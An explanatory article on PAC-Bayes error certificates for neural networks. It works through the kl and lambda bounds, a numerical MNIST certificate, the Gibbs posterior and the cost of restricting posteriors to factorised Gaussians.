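# How loose are PAC-Bayes error certificates for neural networks with factorised Gaussian posteriors, and does it matter for assurance?

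## What does a PAC-Bayes certificate promise?

A PAC-Bayes certificate is an upper bound on the error rate of a trained classifier, and it holds with a probability that the user chooses in advance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework from the 1980s for proving that a machine can learn from examples. "Bayes" refers to the method's use of probability distributions over classifiers, which resemble the priors and posteriors of Bayesian statistics. Researchers have computed such certificates for neural networks since at least 2001. One attraction is that they can compute the bound from the training examples, without setting data aside for a test.

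To get a certificate for a neural network, one has to choose a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual choice is a factorised Gaussian: a separate bell curve for each weight, with no correlations between them. It is easy to fit and sample from, but in theory a different distribution, the Gibbs posterior, is better because it minimises the usual form of the bound. The technical question is how much using a factorised Gaussian instead loosens the certificate, and the practical question is whether that matters for assurance, meaning the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People who need assurance might want a proven upper limit on how often a model fails. A limit far above the real failure rate may be of little use to them, or its looseness may not be their main difficulty.

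### Why counting parameters gives nothing

For a classifier that reads handwritten digits, each example is an image paired with its correct label, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The classifier's true risk is its expected error rate on new examples from this distribution. Nobody can observe the true risk, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average error on the n examples in hand. Both risks use 0-1 loss, which scores a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

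Langford (2005) warns in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that all the results depend on independence, the one assumption in this model that nobody can verify. In the tutorial's example of rain forecasting, each day's weather depends on the previous day's, so independence is at best a reasonable approximation, and only for days that are far apart.

If a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its errors on the n examples behave like independent coin flips, so with probability at least 1 − δ its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.025, that is about half a percentage point.

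Training breaks this reasoning because it picks the classifier after looking at the data, and may pick one that fits the sample well only by chance. The classical fix is to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), where M is the number of candidate classifiers, so that the bound covers all of them at once. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) applies this to a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which takes images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose weights are each +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula gives a bound of about 5.9 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. (The tutorial prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Either figure is called vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what one knew without data.

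With real-valued weights there are infinitely many candidates, so theorists measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that an architecture can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks on 55,000 images from a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The best upper limits known for the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Even the lower limits are too high to give a useful bound, because the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, and a bound of this kind stays above 1 until there are about as many examples as parameters.

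In the same paper, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with one layer of 600 hidden units on random labels. Its training error was 0.007, but it did no better than chance on the test set. The same architecture, trained on the true labels, had a test error of 0.018. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training error and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it cannot drop much below one half.

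### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound includes a penalty that depends on how far training moves a distribution over weights. The user fixes a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior. Q can be any distribution, found by any method, whereas in Bayesian statistics Bayes' rule determines the posterior. The certificate applies to a randomised classifier, a network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Its true and empirical risks are averages, over Q, of the risks of the individual networks.

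The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over weights w drawn from Q, of ln( Q(w) / P(w) )

The KL divergence between the posterior Q and the prior P is zero when the two are equal, and it grows as Q puts more mass where P has little. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the prior is uniform over M candidates and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the same term that appears in the counting bound. The counting bound is therefore a special case, and a posterior spread over many good candidates has a smaller divergence.

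For factorised Gaussians the KL divergence is a sum over weights. A weight with prior mean m₀ and variance σ₀², and with posterior mean m and variance s², contributes

½ [ (m − m₀)²/σ₀² + s²/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/s²) ]

A weight whose posterior matches its prior adds nothing to the KL divergence, so a network with millions of parameters can still have a modest KL divergence. The smallest network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments had 326,000 parameters and a KL divergence of 5,791 nats, while the largest had 2.4 million parameters and 8,558 nats. Their certificates were 0.170 and 0.223, and as far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these results were the first nonvacuous ones for networks with more parameters than training examples. On the random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

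Randomising the weights also raised the test error of Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, from 1.8% with fixed weights to about 3.4%. The certificate applies only to the randomised network.

### The kl bound

The inequality behind most of these numbers compares empirical and true risk by means of a second, smaller divergence. For two error rates q and p, write in lower-case letters

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

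This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p. Now take any prior P fixed without the data, and any δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies the kl bound:

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

Here r(Q) is the empirical risk of the randomised classifier, R(Q) is its true risk, n is the number of examples used to compute r(Q), and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts.

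The bound developed into this form over several years. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. John Langford and Matthias Seeger then put the kl divergence on the left-hand side. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), which first circulated in 2004, reduced the earlier version's ln(2n) term to ln(2√n). Olivier Catoni developed a parallel family of bounds with an adjustable parameter, most fully in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), and proved the first results on how close such methods come to the best achievable risk.

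It is surprising that the bound holds for every posterior, and the proof explains why. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (Thiemann, Igel and colleagues, 2016) gives a compact version. For one fixed set of weights, let k be the kl divergence between the empirical and true risk. Over random draws of the training set, the expected value of exp(nk) is at most 2√n. Maurer proved this for n of 8 or more, and showed that the square root is the right order of growth. The same bound holds after averaging over weights drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the data and so the two averages can be swapped. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of exp(nk) is at most 2√n/δ.

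That is the only step that involves chance, and it does not depend on Q. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan replaces the average over P with an average over Q, for any Q, by adding a KL(Q‖P) term. The convexity of the kl divergence then gives the bound. A user can therefore fit a thousand posteriors to the same data and keep the one with the smallest bound, without correcting for the search. But someone who wants to choose among several priors after seeing the data has to split δ between them.

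The probability 1 − δ is taken over training sets. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with a fresh sample of n examples, the inequality would fail for some posterior in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Once the data are in, a given certificate is either true or false, so δ is not the probability that this particular network's risk exceeds its certified bound. δ is also unrelated to single predictions. Langford accordingly treats results of this type as classical confidence intervals.

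### The lambda bound

The kl bound is awkward to minimise because it is not convex in Q. Thiemann and colleagues derive a looser inequality that behaves better. Write c for the right-hand side of the kl bound, and r and R for the two risks. Whenever q is smaller than p, kl(q‖p) is at least (p − q)²/(2p), which is a refinement of a classical result called Pinsker's inequality. So the kl bound implies

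R − r ≤ √(2Rc)

For any positive λ, the right-hand side is at most λR/2 + c/λ, since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one. Collecting the terms in R on the left, and dividing by 1 − λ/2, gives the lambda bound for any λ between 0 and 2:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / [ nλ(1 − λ/2) ]

Both steps loosen the bound, so the lambda bound is never tighter than the kl bound. But it is linear in the empirical risk and the KL divergence, and for a fixed λ its exact minimiser is the Gibbs posterior. It follows from the kl bound by algebra alone, so it holds for all values of λ simultaneously and the user may tune λ on the data. Catoni's 2007 bounds, by contrast, hold for a value fixed beforehand. For a given posterior the best choice is λ = 2/(√(2r/c + 1) + 1). A sensible routine is to use the lambda bound, or something close to it, as the training objective and then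 evaluate the kl bound at the resulting posterior to get the final certificate.

### From the inequality to a number

Gradient descent cannot work with the 0-1 loss, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions. Networks are instead trained on the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the bounds require a loss between 0 and 1. In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) therefore treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and divide the resulting cross-entropy by its largest possible value, about 9.21. This bounded cross-entropy is 0.25 when the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.1, and 1 when it gives a probability of 0.0001 or less. They fit the posterior with the bounded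 cross-entropy and then compute the certificate with the 0-1 loss. This is valid because the kl bound holds for every posterior, regardless of the objective used to fit it.

The kl bound limits a divergence between r and R, but the user wants a limit on R itself. The risk certificate provides this limit. It is the largest p between r and 1 for which kl(r‖p) is at most c. No simple formula gives this p, but kl(r‖p) increases as p moves from r towards 1, so a computer can search for it. Dziugaite and Roy use Newton's method, and bisection also works.

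One more obstacle remains, which is that r(Q) is an average over infinitely many sets of weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, an early application of PAC-Bayes bounds to neural networks, met the problem with a second confidence step. (Their networks had two hidden units, and 100 or 200 training examples.) Draw m sets of weights from Q and let r̂ be their average error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

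kl( r̂ ‖ r(Q) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m

Inverting this gives an upper limit on r(Q), which replaces r(Q) in the kl bound. The two failure probabilities add, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The probability δ′ is over the random draws of weights, not over training sets, so more computing shrinks this correction without more data. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 sets of weights, which brought their error estimates to within 0.001 to 0.002.

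### A worked certificate

Ujváry and colleagues report the values needed to compute a certificate for the standard ten-digit MNIST. Their network has two hidden layers of 128 units each and 118,282 parameters. The prior and posterior are both factorised Gaussians. The prior is centred on a random starting point, with a variance of 0.03 for every weight. They fit the posterior by mean-field variational inference, which here means gradient descent on the lambda bound with λ set to 1. The randomised classifier misclassifies 12.36% of the n = 60,000 training images. The KL divergence divided by n is 0.0196, so the KL divergence is about 1,176 nats. They accept a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally between the kl bound and the sampling step.

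The logarithmic term, ln(2√60,000/0.025), is about 9.88, which becomes 0.00016 when divided by 60,000. Adding the 0.0196 from the KL divergence gives c = 0.01976. To invert the bound, we find the value of p above the empirical risk of 0.1236 at which the kl divergence equals c. The divergence is 0.0100 at p = 0.175 and 0.0205 at p = 0.200, and it equals c at just under p = 0.199. The certified upper bound on the true risk is therefore about 19.9%, while the same randomised classifier misclassifies 12.0% of the test images.

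Repeating the inversion with parts of c removed or altered shows where the excess comes from.

| What enters the right-hand side | c | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic term only, no KL divergence | 0.00016 | 0.130 |
| Half the KL divergence, δ = 0.025 | 0.00996 | 0.175 |
| KL divergence only, no logarithmic term | 0.01960 | 0.198 |
| Both in full, δ = 0.025 | 0.01976 | 0.199 |
| Both in full, δ = one in a million | 0.01993 | 0.199 |

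The certificate lies 0.079 above the test error. About 0.004 of that gap comes from the training error, which happens to be slightly higher than the test error, rather than from the bound. Nearly all of the rest comes from the KL divergence. Deleting the logarithmic term would lower the certificate by only 0.0004, and cutting the failure probability δ from one in forty to one in a million raises it by about as much. Accepting a larger δ would therefore barely help a user who finds 19.9% too high.

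All these figures assume that the measured training error is exact. With an approximate allowance for the finite number of weight samples, based on the central limit theorem, Ujváry and colleagues report 0.1987. With Langford and Caruana's correction, which gives a strict guarantee, they report 0.2070. This correction is larger than necessary because it treats each draw of weights as a single coin flip, although the error of each draw is already an average over 60,000 images and varies little. It can also raise the certificate by much more. On half of the training images, with at most 3,000 draws, the certificate was 0.2302, against 0.2025 under the approximate allowance.

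The lambda bound is much looser than the kl bound on the same inputs. At λ = 1, its published value is 0.2977, including the sampling correction. The best λ for this posterior is about 0.43, which would lower the value to 0.216 before any sampling correction. That is still above the kl bound's 0.199.

A KL term of under 0.02 can add 0.075 to an error rate because, close to r, the kl divergence grows with the square of the distance between the two rates, so a small c allows a fairly large gap. The size of the gap depends on the training error. If the network had made no training errors, the same c would have given a certificate of 1 − exp(−c), or about 2%. A posterior that moves further from the prior can therefore still have a smaller certificate if it makes enough fewer mistakes on the training data.

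## Which posterior gives the smallest bound, and why is a Gaussian used instead?

A certificate depends on both the training error and the KL divergence, so the best posterior is the one that balances them. For the lambda bound, this posterior has an exact formula. Over a common denominator, the right-hand side of the bound is

[ nλ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / [ nλ(1 − λ/2) ]

For a given λ, only the first two terms depend on Q, so the smallest bound comes from the Q that minimises nλ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), where Q can be any distribution.

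### The Gibbs posterior

Write r(w) for the empirical risk of the network with weights w, so that r(Q) is the average of r(w) over Q. The Gibbs posterior is the distribution

G(w) = P(w) exp(−nλ r(w)) / Z, where Z = the average of exp(−nλ r(w)) over the prior P

It takes the prior and shifts probability towards networks that fit the data. With the 0-1 loss, n r(w) is the number of training errors, so each extra error divides a network's weight by exp(λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 1. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from statistical physics, where r(w) would be an energy and nλ an inverse temperature. (Some papers call any randomised classifier a "Gibbs classifier", whichever posterior it uses.)

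To see why G is the minimiser, take any posterior Q and compare it with G. From the definition of G,

ln( Q(w)/G(w) ) = ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + nλ r(w) + ln Z

Averaging both sides over Q gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) + nλ r(Q) + ln Z

and moving ln Z to the other side gives

nλ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = −ln Z + KL(Q‖G)

The left-hand side is the quantity to minimise. On the right, −ln Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is non-negative and zero only when Q = G. So G is the only minimiser, and the minimum is −ln Z. This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which also appears in the proof of the kl bound. In Alquier's general version, the maximum of E_Q[h] − KL(Q‖P) over Q is ln E_P[exp(h)], where P is the prior. Here h(w) = −nλ r(w).

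The smallest lambda bound that any posterior can reach, for a given λ, is therefore

[ −ln Z + ln(2√n/δ) ] / [ nλ(1 − λ/2) ]

This is a constant plus a multiple of −ln Z. Any other posterior adds KL(Q‖G), divided by the same denominator.

Suppose a fraction p of the prior's mass lies on networks with empirical risk at most ε. Then Z is at least p exp(−nλε), so −ln Z is at most nλε + ln(1/p). If one prior draw in a million has risk that low, ln(1/p) is only 13.8 nats. A small bound therefore requires the prior to put a non-negligible share of its mass on good networks, and the existence of one excellent network doesn't guarantee that.

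### Four classifiers by hand

With only a few classifiers, the whole calculation is short enough to write out. This example uses four, with a prior of ¼ on each, n = 100 examples, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5.

| Classifier | Training errors | exp(−λ × errors) | Gibbs weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.006738 | 0.7275 |
| B | 12 | 0.002479 | 0.2676 |
| C | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0049 |
| D | 50 | 0.00000000001 | under 0.00000001 |

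Z is the average of the third column, 0.002316, and −ln Z is 6.068. The confidence term ln(2√100/0.05) is ln 400, or 5.991. The denominator is 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5, so the bound is (6.068 + 5.991)/37.5, or about 0.322. Here is how other posteriors compare:

| Posterior | Empirical risk | KL divergence | Lambda bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 0.230 | 0 | 0.466 |
| All weight on A | 0.100 | 1.386 | 0.330 |
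| Half on A, half on B | 0.110 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.106 | 0.776 | 0.322 |

Classifier A makes the fewest errors, but a posterior that puts all its weight on A has a KL divergence of ln 4 nats from the prior. Giving B about a quarter of the weight raises the empirical risk slightly and lowers the KL divergence by more than that.

The choice of λ = 0.5 was arbitrary. For this Gibbs posterior, the formula for the best λ gives 0.66. Recomputing the Gibbs weights at 0.66 lowers the bound to 0.311, and applying the formula again gives λ = 0.664, which changes almost nothing. Thiemann and colleagues proposed alternating between these two steps. Neither step can raise the bound, but in general the procedure might stop at a local minimum. They proved that there is only one minimum under certain conditions, and they found only one in all their experiments, even when those conditions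 failed.

### The minimiser of the kl bound

For the posterior at λ = 0.66, the kl bound gives a certificate of 25.1%, much lower than the lambda bound's 31.1%. It is less obvious which posterior minimises the kl bound, because the derivation above relied on a bound that is linear in the empirical risk and the KL divergence, and the kl bound is not.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, found a way round this. They showed that the kl bound is equivalent to a whole family of inequalities, one for each β above zero:

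R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp(−β r(Q) − c) ] / [ 1 − exp(−β) ]

Here c is the right-hand side of the kl bound, as before. All of these inequalities hold at once, and the best β gives exactly the kl certificate. For any fixed β, the posterior that minimises β r(Q) + c gives the smallest bound. This is the earlier problem with β in place of λ, so its solution is a Gibbs posterior. The minimiser of the kl bound is therefore also a Gibbs posterior, but its temperature depends on the data.

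The gradient of the kl bound shows what the temperature is. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived this gradient by differentiating the bound implicitly. If B is the certificate and r the empirical risk, a small change in r matters β times as much as an equal change in c, where

β = ln( B(1 − r) / (r(1 − B)) )

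This is circular, since β determines the posterior, which determines r and B, which determine β, but it can be solved by repeated substitution. In the four-classifier example, β settles at about 1.08 and the certificate falls only from 25.09% to 25.03%, even though the lambda bound's temperature was far off.

*Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (Sahu and Hemachandra, 2019) studies finite sets of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on nine datasets. It gives a closed-form posterior for a bound linear in the risks, but for the kl bound, which is not convex, it gives only an equation with the posterior on both sides. The kl bound was the tightest of the five compared, but minimising it took a lot of computation. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) reports a similar structure for another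 non-linear PAC-Bayes rule. If the prior's empirical risk is below one half, the solution is a Gibbs posterior with a single self-consistent temperature.

### When the Gibbs posterior is Bayesian

The Gibbs posterior looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and normalises. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) showed in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* when it equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior. If the loss is the unrescaled cross-entropy (log-loss), then n r(w) is minus the log-likelihood of all the labels, so exp(−n r(w)) is the likelihood. A Gibbs posterior with exponent −n r(w) is then the Bayesian posterior.

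Z then becomes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. Bayesian statisticians use it to choose between models because it is higher for a model that fits well and lower for one that spreads its prior over many poor explanations. Here, a larger marginal likelihood means a smaller PAC-Bayes bound. Germain and colleagues use this to explain why the Bayesian criterion works. Their explanation assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the model need not be correct.

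The equivalence is limited in three ways. First, the bound that Germain and colleagues start from requires a loss with an upper limit, which the log-loss lacks. They therefore give zero prior probability to any weights that would push the loss outside a chosen range, and they also prove separate bounds for some unbounded losses. Second, the result concerns the log-loss, whereas a certificate for the error rate needs the 0-1 loss. Third, the correspondence is exact only for bounds that trade off risk and KL divergence linearly. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the KL divergence sits under a square root in McAllester's 1999 bound but enters the log marginal likelihood directly.

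With the bounded cross-entropy that Ujváry and colleagues use, the Gibbs posterior is a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, meaning that the likelihood is raised to a power below one. Apart from the effect of the cap on very small probabilities, dividing the loss by 9.21, as they do, is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power λ/9.21. At λ = 1 the power is 0.109, so 60,000 images carry about as much weight as 6,500 would under Bayes' rule. The lambda bound requires λ < 2, so the power is always below 0.22. Bayes' rule sets the power to one, but *The fine print on tempered posteriors*, a 2023 paper, notes that this need not be the best choice for a finite sample.

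### Why the Gibbs posterior is impractical for networks

Z is an average of four numbers when there are four classifiers, but for the network in the worked certificate it is an integral over all 118,282 parameters. It has no known formula, and estimating it by sampling from the prior is not feasible, because almost every draw is an untrained network that contributes practically nothing to the average.

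Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can sample from G even when Z is unknown. They take a random walk through the weights and accept or reject each step using a ratio of probabilities at two points, in which Z cancels. But the samples follow G only in the limit of an infinitely long walk. Ujváry (2023) applies one such method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to this problem in a master's dissertation, *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, and says that the conditions for convergence are difficult if not practically impossible to establish. Successive samples are also correlated, while Langford and Caruana's correction for a finite number of weight samples requires independent ones. Even efficient samplers are often too slow for very large datasets, according to Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015) in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*.

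One might reply that the samples need not follow G exactly, since PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior. That is true, but the bound then requires the KL divergence of the distribution that the samples really come from. Call this distribution Q′. Rearranging the identity from the derivation gives

KL(Q′‖P) = −nλ r(Q′) − ln Z + KL(Q′‖G)

Assuming that the sampler has converged amounts to dropping the last term. That term is positive whenever Q′ differs from G, so the result is then too small even if the value of Z is exact. Underestimating −ln Z makes the result even smaller.

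Underestimating the KL divergence is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the resulting number may not bound the true risk at all, whereas an overestimate gives a looser but still valid certificate. In the worked certificate of the previous section, using half of the KL divergence would have lowered the figure from 19.9% to 17.5%. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal from a sampler's estimate about how tight the bound could be, but the estimate is not a certificate.

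### Fitting a factorised Gaussian

The usual solution is to search only among distributions that are easy to handle, which is called variational inference, or mean-field variational inference when the distributions treat every weight as independent. In the identity from the derivation, −ln Z is the same for all posteriors, so the factorised Gaussian with the smallest lambda bound also has the smallest KL(Q‖G). Fitting the bound and approximating the Gibbs posterior are therefore the same problem, as Alquier and colleagues note for variational families in general.

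Langford and Caruana used a sensitivity analysis to choose how much noise to add to each weight. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly by stochastic gradient descent, and most later work on certificates with Gaussian posteriors does the same. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, call these methods "PAC-Bayes with Backprop". A typical run with the lambda bound as the objective goes as follows.

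1. Choose a prior mean m₀ and variance σ₀² for every weight, without using the data that will enter the bound. Start the posterior at the prior, with m = m₀ and s = σ₀.
2. For each weight, draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian and set w = m + sε. This gives one network from the current posterior.
3. Run a small batch of training examples through this network and compute the average bounded cross-entropy.
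4. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of this loss with respect to each w, and from it the gradients with respect to m and s.
5. Add the gradient of the KL divergence, divided by nλ, and move m and s a small step downhill.
6. Repeat from step 2 for many passes through the data, then freeze m and s.

Step 2 uses the reparameterisation trick to differentiate the objective's average over Q, even though training changes Q itself. Writing w as m + sε puts all the randomness in ε, whose distribution never changes, and makes m and s ordinary inputs. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w, then the derivative with respect to m is g, and the derivative with respect to s is gε. Averaged over many draws of ε and many batches, these give the correct gradient.

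The KL term needs no sampling because each weight's contribution has the closed form given in the previous section. The derivatives of that contribution are (m − m₀)/σ₀² for the mean and s/σ₀² − 1/s for the standard deviation. The first pulls the mean back towards its prior value. The second is negative when s is below σ₀, so gradient descent pushes s up unless fitting the data requires a precise value for that weight.

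Using the cross-entropy in step 3, instead of the 0-1 loss, can change which posterior minimises the bound. In ordinary training, one hopes that the two losses have roughly the same minima. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that this does not carry over to PAC-Bayes bounds, because the scale of the loss also sets its weight relative to the KL divergence. A posterior that balances the cross-entropy well against the KL divergence can be too far from the prior, or too close to it, for the error rate. Practitioners often compensate by multiplying the KL term by a factor tuned by trial and error. Earlier work generally used factors below one, but García-Pérez and colleagues found that the best factor can be above one.

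Training may also fail to find the best factorised Gaussian. For a fixed λ, the lambda bound is convex over all distributions, but Thiemann and colleagues warn that it can lose this convexity when the posterior is restricted to Gaussians. Gradient descent may then settle in a local minimum.

The final certificate is valid despite these problems, because the kl bound holds for every posterior. After training, one draws a fresh set of independent networks from the frozen Gaussian (García-Pérez and colleagues draw 150,000) and measures their 0-1 error on the data. The certificate then follows as in the previous section. Independent draws from a Gaussian are simple to produce, since each needs one random number per weight and there is no Markov chain to check for convergence.

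The main advantage of the Gaussian is that the KL term can be computed exactly. The form, mean and variance of both the prior and the posterior are known, so the KL divergence is a finite sum that a computer can evaluate to within rounding error. In the worked certificate, 1,176 nats is the actual divergence from the prior of the distribution that generates the network's predictions. A poorly fitted Gaussian makes the certificate higher than it could be, but it cannot cause the KL term to be underestimated.

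## What decides how much the Gaussian restriction costs?

The tightness gap is the bound at the best factorised Gaussian minus the bound at the Gibbs posterior. For the lambda bound, this gap has an exact formula and depends on the shape of the Gibbs posterior, mainly on how strongly the weights depend on one another and how many separate regions of weight space contain good networks.

### The gap is a KL divergence

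As before, G is the Gibbs posterior. Let F be a factorised Gaussian. By the identity from the previous section, the lambda bound at any posterior Q exceeds the bound at G by KL(Q‖G), divided by nλ(1 − λ/2). For Q = F this gives

bound at F − bound at G = KL(F‖G) / [ nλ(1 − λ/2) ]

At λ = 1 the gap is 2 KL(F‖G)/n. This identity holds for any distribution, so it can be checked on the four classifiers of the previous section. Putting all the weight on classifier A gives a divergence from G of −ln 0.7275, or 0.318 nats. Dividing by n/2 = 37.5 gives 0.0085, which matches the difference between the two bounds in the table (0.330 and 0.322) up to rounding.

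The algebra gives equality in every case, although Ujváry states this result as an inequality, with the gap at least as large as the right-hand side, and treats F = P as a special case. Physicists use the same identity when they approximate interacting particles by independent ones. As *The Vertex Sample Complexity of Free Energy is Polynomial* (2018) points out, the error in the free energy is the divergence between the closest product distribution and the true one.

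With 60,000 examples and λ = 1, every 300 nats of KL(F‖G) add one percentage point to the bound. Each nat adds more at any other λ, because λ(1 − λ/2) is largest at λ = 1. If λ is optimised separately for F and G, the gap between their bounds lies between the values the formula gives at those two settings.

The formula compares bounds on the loss that defines G. For neural networks that is usually the bounded cross-entropy, so a "point" here means a hundredth of that loss's range. For certificates on the error rate, the formula is only a guide, because G does not minimise the error-rate bound. Each extra nat of divergence from the prior has a similar effect on that bound, though, raising the kl bound by about 2.1/n near the worked certificate of 19.9%.

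### Correlated weights

The loss is often close to quadratic near a network's trained weights. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, plotted the loss along random lines through the trained weights of small image classifiers. The curves were close to parabolas where the study's Gaussian posteriors had most of their mass.

If the loss is exactly quadratic and the prior is Gaussian, then G is Gaussian as well. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The precision matrix of G, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is Λ = nλH + I/σ₀², where I is the identity matrix. For d weights, a factorised Gaussian with the same mean as G and variances sᵢ² has

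KL(F‖G) = ½ [ Σ Λᵢᵢsᵢ² − d − Σ ln sᵢ² − ln det Λ ]

Setting the derivative with respect to each sᵢ² to zero gives sᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ, and then

KL(F‖G) = ½ [ Σ ln Λᵢᵢ − ln det Λ ]

1/Λᵢᵢ is the variance of weight i under G when all the other weights are held fixed. It is never larger than the weight's overall variance under G, so the best factorised Gaussian is too narrow wherever weights are correlated.

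For two weights with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats, which is negligible on its own. But if all 118,282 weights of the MNIST network in the worked certificate came in such pairs, the total would be about 49,100 nats. That would add 1.64 to the bound, making it vacuous, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The gap is unlikely to be that large for a real network, because the prior is a factorised Gaussian, so the best F can be no worse than the prior. The gap is therefore at most r(P)/(1 − λ/2), or 2r(P) at λ = 1, where r(P) is the average loss of untrained networks drawn from the prior. A gap of 1.64 would require r(P) to be at least 0.82, whereas a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a bounded cross-entropy of only 0.25.

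For many weights, the penalty is probably far below 0.83 nats per pair because the data barely constrain those weights. Take two weights that affect the loss only through their sum. Let h be the ratio of the curvature that the data contribute for each weight (nλ times the second derivative of the loss) to the prior's precision, 1/σ₀².

| Data curvature relative to the prior, h | Correlation under G | Cost in nats |
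|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.004 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| 9 | −0.90 | 0.83 |
| 99 | −0.99 | 1.96 |

When h is small, G stays close to the prior, which has independent weights, so a factorised Gaussian can match it almost exactly. A weight attached to an input that is always zero doesn't affect the loss, so it adds nothing to the gap. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor predictor of the gap.

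The cost can also be large when all pairwise correlations are weak. Suppose ten weights affect the loss only through their sum, again with h = 9. No two of them have a correlation stronger than −0.11, yet the cost is ½(10 ln 10 − ln 91), or 9.3 nats. Under G, each weight keeps 90% of its prior variance because the other nine can compensate for it. Under F, the weights cannot compensate for one another, so every variance must shrink to a tenth of its prior value. Neural networks may often have weights that affect the loss through a sum, since each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs.

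A Gaussian that includes some of the correlations would recover part of this cost.

### Several modes

The quadratic picture describes one region of good networks, or mode, and G may have many. Suppose that it has K modes of equal mass, with practically nothing between them, and that F lies entirely within the first. There, the density of G is 1/K times the density g₁ of the first mode taken alone, so

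KL(F‖G) = KL(F‖g₁) + ln K

Stretching a single Gaussian over several modes would usually be worse, because much of its mass would fall in the gaps between them, where G is almost zero. The penalty for missing modes grows only with the logarithm of their number, so it stays small unless that number is enormous. For a million equal modes, the penalty is 13.8 nats, or 0.05 points at n = 60,000 and λ = 1.

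Neural networks have enormous numbers of equivalent modes, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 128 units can be rearranged in 128! ways, and the natural logarithm of 128! is 496.4. The penalty for two such layers is therefore about 993 nats, or 3.3 points.

This looseness arises only if the prior treats all the rearranged copies alike, as a zero-centred prior does when it gives all the weights in a layer the same variance. According to Ujváry, Dziugaite and Roy showed that with a zero-centred prior one could build a posterior that includes the symmetric copies and lies closer to the prior, but that computing it is intractable. They centred the prior on the random starting weights instead, which breaks the symmetry.

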